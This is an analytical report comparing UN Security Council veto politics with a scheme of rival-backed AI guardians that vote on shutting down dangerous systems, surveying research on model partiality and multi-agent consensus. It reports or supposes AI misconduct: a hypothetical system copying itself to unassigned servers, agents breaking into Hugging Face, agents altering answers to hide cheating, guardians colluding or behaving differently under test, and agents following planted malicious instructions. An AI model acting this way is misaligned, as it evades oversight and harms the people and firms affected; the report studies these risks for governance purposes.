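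In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that permanent members not veto military intervention to protect people if a majority supported it and their own "vital state interests" were not involved. Each member would judge its own vital interests, so any of them could still have cast a veto by claiming that such an interest was at stake. Even so, China, Russia and the United States reportedly kept any such promise out of the declaration that world leaders adopted in 2005.

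Five small states, including Singapore and Switzerland, tried again in 2012 with a draft General Assembly resolution. The UN's chief legal officer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority, and the permanent members opposed it. Some other states worried that it would distract from larger reforms of the Council. The sponsors withdrew the draft.

Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2015) lists three new proposals that were circulating by October 2015, one of them from the Elders, a group of former leaders. The other two became formal pledges. One is a declaration by France and Mexico, supported by 107 states, which calls on the permanent members to agree voluntarily not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity.

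The other pledge, a code of conduct drafted by a group of smaller states, applies to elected members too. Those who join promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain made the word "credible" a condition of its support. Just over two thirds of the UN's members, 130 states, back the code.

The table compares each permanent member's use of the veto since 1990 with its support for the two pledges and the 2022 veto initiative.

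| Permanent member | Vetoes cast, 1990 to October 2026 | French and Mexican declaration | Code of conduct | Co-sponsored the veto initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 44 | No | No | No |
| United States | 27 | No | No | Yes |
| China | 20 | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the permanent members, only Britain and France support the pledges, and both had already stopped using the veto. The pledges may still make it more embarrassing for either to start again, but they don't limit the three states that cast all the vetoes in the table. In September 2025 many states wanted an Assembly resolution on atrocities to mention the veto explicitly, but some of the permanent members had the reference removed.

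### Debate after a veto

The veto initiative instead lets the veto stand but requires the General Assembly to meet within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already considering the same situation. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 April 2022, after a campaign led by Liechtenstein. The state that cast the veto gets an early place on the speakers' list. It does not have to explain itself, but every such state has chosen to speak.

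The United States had reason to support the initiative even though it uses the veto itself. Two months earlier, Russia had vetoed the draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the initiative offered another way to draw attention to that veto. Security Council Report adds that the United States risked little, because the Assembly already discussed many American vetoes in the emergency special session on Israel and the Palestinians.

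Vetoes have become more frequent since the initiative began, blocking 23 proposals compared with about 15 in the previous four and a half years. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, and nobody can count the vetoes that the prospect of a debate may have discouraged. Still, Security Council Report concludes that the initiative has not curtailed use of the veto.

A debate also lets the vetoing state defend itself. China's deputy ambassador told the Assembly on 1 October 2026 that his country had voted against the Iran panel to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", according to Global Issues. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, acknowledged at the same meeting that the initiative could not replace effective action by the Council.

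### Whether the law already limits the veto

The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan argues that no new promise is necessary in the worst cases, because international law already forbids some vetoes. As Security Council Report summarises her argument, vetoing action against atrocities can violate rules from three sources:

- *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, including the ban on genocide, that no treaty can override;
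- the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, from which the veto itself comes;
- other treaties, including the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war.

The Genocide Convention provides the clearest support, because it requires states to prevent genocide as well as not to commit it. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide. For a permanent member, those means could include its vote in the Security Council.

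Sceptics doubt that this amounts to a duty to let a particular resolution pass. Security Council Report quotes Ian Johnstone's view that diplomats carefully worded the 2005 declaration to avoid giving the Council a legal duty to stop mass atrocities. A permanent member can also argue that a draft would make matters worse, as the United States argued about Gaza ceasefire resolutions. Trahan's argument is more convincing for genocide than for war crimes, which occur in almost every war. A ban on vetoes wherever there are war crimes would remove much of the power that the permanent members received in 1945.

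Trahan suggests that the Assembly ask the Court for an advisory opinion or adopt a resolution itself. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called for an opinion in September 2025. Asking too early could backfire if the judges found that the law did not limit the veto, and Trahan suggests that it might be better to build support for her view first. A favourable opinion would not bind the permanent members. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping even after the Court's 1962 opinion went against them. The Council would also still have to decide whether an unlawful veto counted.

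### Why consent is not enough

A permanent member can easily give up vetoes it does not expect to need, but it is less willing to give up those that protect its own wars or its allies. Those are the vetoes that others most want to limit, so voluntary pledges tend to attract the states whose restraint matters least. Russia, China and the United States would also gain little from such pledges beyond a better reputation.

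Agreeing to a limit in advance does not solve the problem if the same states can later decide what they agreed to. All five permanent members accepted the obligatory abstention when they ratified the Charter. But the Council itself applies the rule, and a permanent member that enforces it against a rival sets a precedent that others could use against it.

The snapback rule on Iran worked better because it avoided both difficulties. In return, Russia and China received a nuclear deal they wanted, and once the process started, it needed no further consent from them until enforcement began. But the sanctions fell on Iran, and no permanent member has accepted a similar rule for sanctions against itself.

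## How far AI guardians with rival backers resemble the permanent members

For a rule on AI guardians to be useful, the states and firms backing them would have to agree to be bound by it. The same difficulty has defeated most limits on the veto. But guardians, unlike the governments that hold the veto, are machines that people built and can rebuild, so only part of the Council's record should apply to them.

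### Three guardians and one switch

Suppose that State A, its rival State B and an AI firm in State A each back a guardian. The backers have agreed to give the guardians one joint power. If all three judge an AI system dangerous, data centres in both states must stop running it. If they don't all agree, the system keeps running. The backers also let one another's guardians examine activity in their data centres, under an access agreement they renew every year.

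A laboratory in State B then trains a system that starts copying itself to servers it wasn't assigned. The guardians of State A and the firm propose cutting it off. State B's guardian refuses, saying the copies are ordinary backups. The records that could settle the question are on the laboratory's machines.

About four in five of the proposals vetoed in the Council since 2011 threatened the vetoing state or a government it supported. State B has the same incentive to shield its laboratory. It could do so without telling its guardian to lie, by training it on State B's definition of a dangerous system or showing it only the laboratory's account of events. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems favour the countries and companies behind them. Even if today's systems turned out to be impartial, State B would still have a reason to bias its guardian.

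State B may be able to block a cut-off without openly refusing it. If State A's guardian expects a refusal, it may propose closer monitoring instead, much as Bahrain dropped the authorisation of force from its Hormuz draft. If the backers agreed to keep the guardians' messages, those messages could leave a better record of threats to refuse than diplomats' private talks do. But even complete logs would not show a proposal that a guardian never made because it had correctly predicted a refusal.

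State B can also decline to renew the yearly access agreement, as Russia did with the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. The power to cut off a dangerous system would remain, but the other guardians would have much less evidence for using it. Monitoring of AI can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. If the laboratory moves its work to a data centre that the agreement doesn't list, or builds a system whose workings the guardians can't interpret, they can monitor less of its work even though the agreement is still in force.

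State A can act outside the scheme if the copies run on servers it controls. The United States already has some similar power over China. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The department did not need permission from a joint body to do this. In Voeten's model, an outside option like this would make State B more willing to accept a compromise, such as a pause in training while inspectors visit.

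But cutting off a rival's computers to stop a dangerous system looks the same as cutting them off to win a race. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the American rules as an attempt to suppress China's AI development. State B would probably make the same complaint about an alarm raised in good faith. It may also be able to retaliate. China has suspended a ban on exporting to the United States certain minerals used in chips, and on 24 November it extended the suspension without ruling out other measures.

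State A has a weaker alternative to agreement if the laboratory uses State B's chips on State B's territory. State A would then have to sabotage or attack the data centre, which would carry the same risk of war that kept NATO from enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine.

### A veto over risky acts and a veto over protection

In the three-guardian case, the veto blocks protective action, so the system keeps running and people remain exposed to it while the guardians disagree. A veto over risky acts has the opposite effect. If all three guardians had to agree before anyone released a system that could operate weapons without human approval, a disagreement would prevent its release. People would then also lose any good the system might have done.

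The Security Council veto prevents the UN from authorizing a war against a great power, as Inis Claude wanted, but it has also blocked aid deliveries and chemical weapons investigations.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes committees that could veto the transfer or deployment of an AI system, though not research or publication, when they find a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or violations of international law. Thresholds set in advance would trigger the veto, which could be appealed. AI researchers already write ethics statements and impact assessments, but these give nobody the authority to stop a project. Universities and funders could begin without a new treaty by writing the veto power into their contracts and grants.

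Competition is central to the argument. A university that turns down military money loses the income, and a less scrupulous university takes the work. If a veto bound every university, none would lose out to a rival by refusing.

In the simple model of this in the paper's appendix, responsibility is spread over *n* actors, and each coordinates with the others with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the paper's default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this share is about 13%.

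Each actor also chooses a level of restraint *r*, from 0 to 1, to maximise its payoff:

U = β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

Here *r̄* is the average restraint of an actor's competitors, β is the advantage of taking military work, γ is the prestige of declining it, and κ is the burden of restraint. When every actor responds optimally to the others, they all choose *r* = γ/(2κ + β). The default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6) give *r* = 0.15. The model multiplies the enforceable share by the level of restraint, so even the most thorough ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm.

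With a veto, the model sets the enforceable share at 100% and restraint at whatever level the veto requires. The large improvement is therefore an assumption. Sahoo and colleagues have no data on real vetoes to support it, though they call for studies that would collect some. The argument about competition is still plausible without the numbers.

The model also leaves out any harm from blocking an action that should go ahead. That may be an acceptable simplification for a weapons contract, but it would be badly misleading for the laboratory in State B, where blocking the cut-off leaves the danger in place. The paper also calls for people exposed to surveillance or automated targeting to share in the decision, whereas the permanent members received their vetoes because they were powerful.

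Rivals could abuse a veto over risky acts too. State B's guardian might refuse every release by the firm to slow State A down, or State B might withhold its approval until State A lifted its chip restrictions, much as the Soviet Union bargained with its vetoes on UN membership. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture a veto, and between rival states that risk would exist from the start.

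Risky acts are also difficult to separate from protective ones, because the same tool can serve both. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said that it had defended itself with a Chinese model because American tools were more restricted, so restrictions meant to prevent attacks had apparently hindered a defence. This is one company's account, and the same restrictions may have stopped other attackers. Still, Hugging Face was able to use a rival country's model. If the guardians of both countries had needed to approve each use of a powerful security tool, the company might have had no model to defend itself with.

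A veto also needs somebody to enforce it. Sahoo and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for their veto, because its inspections constrain what states do with nuclear material. But the agency can't stop a state that breaks the rules. It can only report the violation to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto the response. The guardians would face the same problem if the firm released a system they had refused to approve. Withdrawing the system would be a protective action, which any one guardian could block under the agreement.

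### Differences between guardians and governments

No outsider can rewrite a permanent member's judgement, but a backer can retrain its guardian or switch it off. The backer is therefore the closer counterpart of a permanent member, and the guardian is more like its ambassador. Even this comparison overstates the guardian's independence, because other members notice when a government replaces a disobedient ambassador, whereas a backer could alter a guardian overnight without changing its name or manner. If State B's guardian can vote against State B only until State B corrects it, the scheme differs little from a council of the three backers, except that the guardians work faster than human staff.

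If a state can switch its guardian off, the voting rules have to deal with its absence. The Council faced this problem in 1950, when its members decided that the absent Soviet Union could not block action in Korea. If a cut-off needs three votes in favour, State B can prevent it by switching its guardian off. If an absent guardian doesn't count, State A has a reason to disable State B's guardian before the vote.

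However, guardians may be open to inspection in ways that governments are not. We can only infer from speeches and circumstances why Russia vetoed the chemical weapons investigation in Syria. A tester could give State B's guardian the same evidence twice and change only the laboratory's nationality. If the guardian votes to cut off foreign laboratories but spares domestic ones, it is biased.

Testers could look for pocket vetoes in a similar way. They could tell State A's guardian that the others will agree to anything reasonable, and see whether it then proposes the cut-off it had left out. This test wouldn't work on the Council, because nobody can rerun a Council negotiation with one fact changed.

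These tests work only if State B lets its rivals examine the guardian it really uses. State B might refuse, because a thorough test would also reveal how to deceive the guardian. The guardian could also behave differently during a test. According to Stanciuc, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI agents had recently changed their answers to hide their cheating.

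Guardians could also fail without deadlocking. They might share a blind spot if their makers used similar data and methods, or they might collude to hide something from all three backers. Bengio described coordinated cyberattacks by AI agents that summer, although agents from a single company may find it easier to cooperate than guardians with rival makers. A unanimity rule that protects State B from two hostile guardians would not protect anyone if all three colluded. The Council's members can also agree on something harmful, as when they voted unanimously to shrink the UN force in Rwanda, but they are at least the governments that the public holds responsible.

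Unlike the two states, the firm is subject to a government. State A can order it to hand over records, change its guardian or shut down a system, and State A's courts can punish it if it refuses. The permanent members are under no such authority, and the UN could not force the Soviet Union and France to pay for peacekeeping. The firm is therefore easier to restrain, but its vote is less independent. State A could publicly vote for a cut-off while privately pressing the firm to block it. Britain and France have benefited in a similar way from American vetoes.

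### The cost of delay

Delay during a war can be deadly, as it was in Rwanda, but an army usually changes little while the Council argues over it. AI systems, by contrast, are improving quickly. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling about every four months.

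At that rate, the length of the tasks AI systems can do would double three times during a one-year deadlock, an eightfold increase. If the best systems could do one-hour tasks when the guardians began arguing, they could do a full day's work by the end of the year. The table applies the same rate to three delays from the Council's record.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
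| Dispute procedure and notice period in the Iran snapback | up to 65 days | 1.4 times |
| From the closure of the Syria investigation to the OPCW's decision to assign blame itself | 7 months | 3.4 times |
| From the closure of the North Korea panel to its replacement's first report | 13 months | 9.5 times |

The improvement may slow down, and doubling a system's time horizon doesn't make it twice as dangerous. The guardians could also improve during the deadlock. But the backers' agreements would stay the same until the backers revised them, so an access rule or danger threshold written for last year's systems might be of little use.

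An incident can also unfold faster than a vote. In its reconstruction of the July attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or roughly 3,500 a day. The UN's fastest procedure for bypassing a veto, an emergency special session, allows 24 hours just to convene the meeting. Guardians could exchange evidence and vote in seconds, but the hardest disagreements would go back to their backers, who would take as long as governments and company boards usually do.

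### Where the United States and China stand

The Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. It had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to Security Council Report. France, which held the presidency, convened the meeting. Bengio spoke, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

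Amodei asked for an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and a system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Altman said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, and said they could slow down if they chose.

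The United States opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

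China's position sounds more favourable to joint action, but calling for emergency cooperation in general is very different from letting a foreign guardian shut down a Chinese laboratory. The Council could not impose such a scheme on either country, because each could veto it.

The two governments have instead begun to talk directly. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

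US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel is meant to let each side quickly warn the other of a serious incident, in a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

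A commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, argued that the channel could not rest on an oral promise. It proposed that the two sides define what counts as a serious risk, then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. These are sensible priorities, because the channel depends on a state reporting its own failures. In the three-guardian case, State B would have no reason to send a warning as long as it believed, or preferred to believe, that the copies were backups.

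The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Neither government seems to have published a result since.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and that the two have yet to decide which operations count as major military actions. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, but he also said that "whoever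 wins SI wins".

So far, these arrangements avoid the veto problem because they don't require a joint decision. Each side can warn the other and then act as it likes. That is less than the three guardians were supposed to achieve, but it could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Council served a similar purpose during the October 1973 war.

### The firms' pledges on outside evaluators

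AI firms have promised outsiders more access than the governments have promised each other. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, committed Anthropic to working with outside evaluators embedded in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both firms, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls and outside auditors.

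On 3 December the signatories met officials to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each firm agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and is to announce by then a process for making sure its models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the firms "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

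An evaluator inside a firm can see evidence that a rival's guardian would struggle to get, and doesn't need a foreign government's permission. But a firm that invites an evaluator in can end the arrangement, much as a permanent member can let a monitoring mandate lapse, and a firm that hires its own auditor can look for a more agreeable one. The White House described the auditors' job as monitoring the safety of models. If an auditor found a dangerous system and the firm would not stop it, the American government would have to decide whether to act against a company it relies on to stay ahead of China.

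## Tests of whether AI systems favour their backers and can decide together

To check whether a guardian protects its backer, an auditor could start with methods that researchers already use on commercial AI models, mostly large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Researchers have examined how the models discuss their makers' scandals, which side they take in disputes between the United States and China, and how they vote on UN resolutions.

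### Loyalty to the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. They used 25 requests, such as asking whether a story was accurate or what it implied about the company's chief executive. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the test, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

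Raw scores would be misleading, because some models are gentle with every company and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how much each model, story, request and judge usually raised or lowered the score. Partiality is the favour a model shows its own maker beyond these effects. In theory it ranges from −1, for a model as harsh as possible on its maker and as kind as possible to everyone else, to 1 for the reverse.

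| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from the first four companies were more lenient towards their makers. The effect is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI, which a user would hardly notice in a single conversation. A bias of this size could tip a guardian's judgement in close cases, where guardians are most likely to disagree, but it would not make a guardian excuse an obvious disaster.

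The study doesn't show where the partiality comes from. A company might train its model to protect its reputation, either deliberately or accidentally, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop this goal by itself. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the least partiality. That could be progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising that they were being tested. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain because they rest on only about 15 and 12 stories, respectively.

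A model that favours its maker on one subject may not do so on another. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read posts tagged with a company's name and estimated the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Two OpenAI models gave the same estimate whether or not the tag was OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google.

A model's loyalty may also depend on what it is told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by adding one line to each model's instructions that told it, sometimes falsely, which model it was. The models associated "good" more strongly with whichever company matched the name in that line, even when the company was fictitious. A backer might therefore be able to change which company its guardian favours with a single sentence. An auditor could give the guardian a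 false name to see whether the bias disappears. But associating a company with a pleasant word is only weak evidence that a model would refuse to shut down that company's systems.

### Loyalty to the home country

Early work on national bias had difficulty separating the effect of a model's origin from that of the language of the conversation. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the UN's six official languages. Each model then rated how positive its own descriptions were. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changed both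 the maker and the language, but each also mattered when Buyl and colleagues examined it separately.

*Echoes of Power* (2025) similarly found, from 50 questions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek, that each model reflected the perspective of its home country. Another weakness of such tests is that some models agree with almost anything, so a model that accepts a pro-American statement may also accept the opposite one.

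In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the models whether they agreed with two opposite versions of each statement. For example, one version was that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other swapped "preserve" and "undermine". Scores ran from −2 (most favourable to China) to 2 (most favourable to the United States), and a model that agreed with both versions scored zero. The test covered seven topics in English and Mandarin. Each model received each version 64 times in each language, for 19,712 answers in total.

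The five Chinese models averaged −0.75, and every one leaned towards China. The five American models averaged 0.12 and fell on both sides of zero. The gap between the two groups was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the role of the dollar. The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's origin. Asking in Mandarin moved all eleven models towards China, by 0.84 on average, whereas asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12. This suggests that the shift comes from the text available in Mandarin, although Guey and colleagues did not test this by changing the training data.

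Two honest backers could therefore get different verdicts from the same guardian model if they gave it the same records in different languages. The scores do not show which verdict would be right, because zero on this scale is the midpoint between two positions, and the facts may support one position better than the other.

Governments have begun to test their rivals' models as well. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this figure came from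 a set of politically sensitive questions.

CAISI's finding fits the other evidence, but its release gives no comparable count for the American government's narratives. The release also quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese backer would have little reason to accept such an evaluation as neutral, just as Russia didn't accept American evidence about its own allies.

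CAISI's security tests may be more important for guardians, because a guardian that favours its backer is at least predictable, while one that can be hijacked could be used by anyone who learned how. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

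### Models that vote as states

UN voting records offer another way to test models, since researchers can compare a model's vote with a real one. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, collected Security Council drafts, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024 into a test called UNBench. In one task, a model reads a draft and votes as the representative of a given country. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 72%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to votes for, votes against and abstentions, so a model that always votes yes would score only 33%.

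That correction is necessary because nearly all the votes in the sample were yes. Of 17,430 votes, 391 were abstentions and only 16 were against. Permanent members cast 47 vetoes between 2000 and 2019 alone, so the voting task must leave most vetoes out. It can show that a model can roughly predict who abstains on what, but it has too few negative votes to show that a model can predict a veto. GPT-4o did less well at predicting whether a draft would pass, with a balanced accuracy of 68%. Only 98 of the 1,978 drafts in that task had failed. Both models have since been overtaken, so these are early results.

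Predicting a state's vote is also different from sharing its interests. A historian can be sure Russia will veto a draft and still wish it wouldn't. A guardian that predicts refusals well could make pocket vetoes more common, while one that shares its backer's interests may itself refuse.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) tested what models prefer when they have no role to play by having four of them vote on 5,555 General Assembly resolutions that had divided the members. GPT-5 supported nearly all of the resolutions, Claude Sonnet often abstained, and DeepSeek opposed more than any other model. All four models, including the three made in the United States, ended up furthest from the US position. The models frequently endorsed broad principles, such as self-determination or arms control, in resolutions that the United States had rejected as parts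 of a larger diplomatic package.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a conflicting result. It compares four models' votes with those of 200 real Assembly delegates and finds that three of the models, GPT and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, tended to disagree with China and North Korea. The method may explain part of the conflict, because this study used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A model that approves almost everything therefore gets a low score for agreeing with a state that does the same.

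Neither study found that models simply vote like their home governments. This is consistent with the results on Taiwan, because Taiwan is the subject of a specific dispute between the United States and China, while most Assembly resolutions are more general. A guardian might likewise apply a rule on dangerous systems fairly in the abstract but relax it for a laboratory in its home country.

A backer could also tell its guardian which side to take. Once instructed, GPT-4o voted reasonably well as many different countries, although role-play doesn't entirely remove a model's own leanings. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models predicted most individual members' votes in 2024 but did badly on abstentions and struggled to imitate politicians whose views differed from the models' own. *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and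 colleagues, 2025) used Security Council records to test models for bias towards the five permanent members and found that the models generally favoured the Western ones.

Newer simulations let models negotiate or choose policies over several rounds, but the results are hard to apply to governments. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with groups of students at American universities who had represented countries and organisations in four exercises, including one on the US-China trade war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines the models' private reasoning as well as their moves, but expressly does not claim that the models behave like states.

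### Unanimity without rival interests

Requiring models to agree unanimously on an answer lowers their scores very little, as long as none of them has a reason to hold out. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three agents, all running on the same model, questions with known answers. Under the consensus rules, the agents revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they discussed several answers and then chose between them. The table gives the scores, in percent, for the smaller of the two models tested.

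| Task | Voting (average of three rules) | Majority consensus | Unanimous consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

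Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning. Voting's advantage comes almost entirely from two tasks, reading comprehension and murder mysteries. The difference between majority and unanimous consensus never exceeds 2.3 points. Consensus groups needed 1.4 rounds on average and voting groups 3.4, but the voting groups had to talk for three rounds before they could vote.

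Language models may agree too readily. A fourth voting rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked, and they approved nearly all of them, so the vote failed to produce a decision 59% of the time. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that consensus generally worked better than voting for larger models but worse for small ones, which tended to adopt the first or most popular argument even when it was wrong.

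The agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' study were all working toward the correct answer, whereas a permanent member of the Council may fully understand a draft and still want it to fail. The study's results are therefore better evidence about pooling knowledge than about vetoes.

### Deadlock and shared mistakes

AI agents can fail to agree even when they have no stake in the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50. The agents then had 50 rounds to agree on one of those starting numbers, with no preference for any of them. The game ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

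Of 600 runs in which every agent was honest, only 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four agreed 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. When the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although none were, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, and guardians with rival backers would have much more reason to suspect each other.

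Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer, but the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong number. The two-thirds stopping rule helps to explain this. In a group of twelve with four malicious agents, eight must vote to stop, so if the malicious agents never do, every honest agent has to. A single hesitant honest agent can then keep the game going, which gives each of them something close to a veto.

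These were small models from a single family, so more capable ones may do better. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on better models. In classical computer science, a group can tolerate *B* malicious members if it has at least 3*B* + 1 members. Groups of language-model agents failed to agree even when they met this condition. Adding a conventional algorithm that filters the agents' proposals restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

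This remedy would be difficult to apply to the three guardians of State A, State B and the firm. By the classical formula, a group needs at least four guardians to tolerate one malicious member, unless their messages carry unforgeable signatures. More fundamentally, filters of this kind conflict with the purpose of a veto, because they discard outlying proposals and a veto is meant to stop the others from discarding one member's objection.

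Models from different makers can also make the same mistake. *AI as UNHRC Decision-Maker* compares twelve models with human panels on 168 selections for posts under the UN Human Rights Council. A majority vote of all twelve matched the panels only half as often as the best single model, because the models tended to differ from the panels in the same ways. The panels may not always have chosen well, but three guardians could still provide much less than three independent opinions.

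Collusion, in which guardians cooperate to protect a dangerous system or one another from shutdown, could produce the same votes as a shared mistake. An agent's failure to settle on a number is not evidence for or against collusion, because the agents in these games had nothing to protect.

### An experiment with a real power to block

None of these studies tested guardians with rival backers and a real power to block. In most of them the models had no backers with competing interests, and no vote decided whether a working AI system stayed on. An experiment that tested this could run as follows:

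1. Three teams of people each prepare a guardian from a different company's model, with American and Chinese models both represented. Each team also owns a simulated laboratory.
2. On isolated computers, the laboratories run AI systems that either copy themselves to forbidden servers or make ordinary backups. The organisers know which is which, but the guardians see only the records.
3. The guardians exchange messages and vote on whether to cut a system off. A program carries out the result without asking anyone, so a successful refusal leaves the system running.
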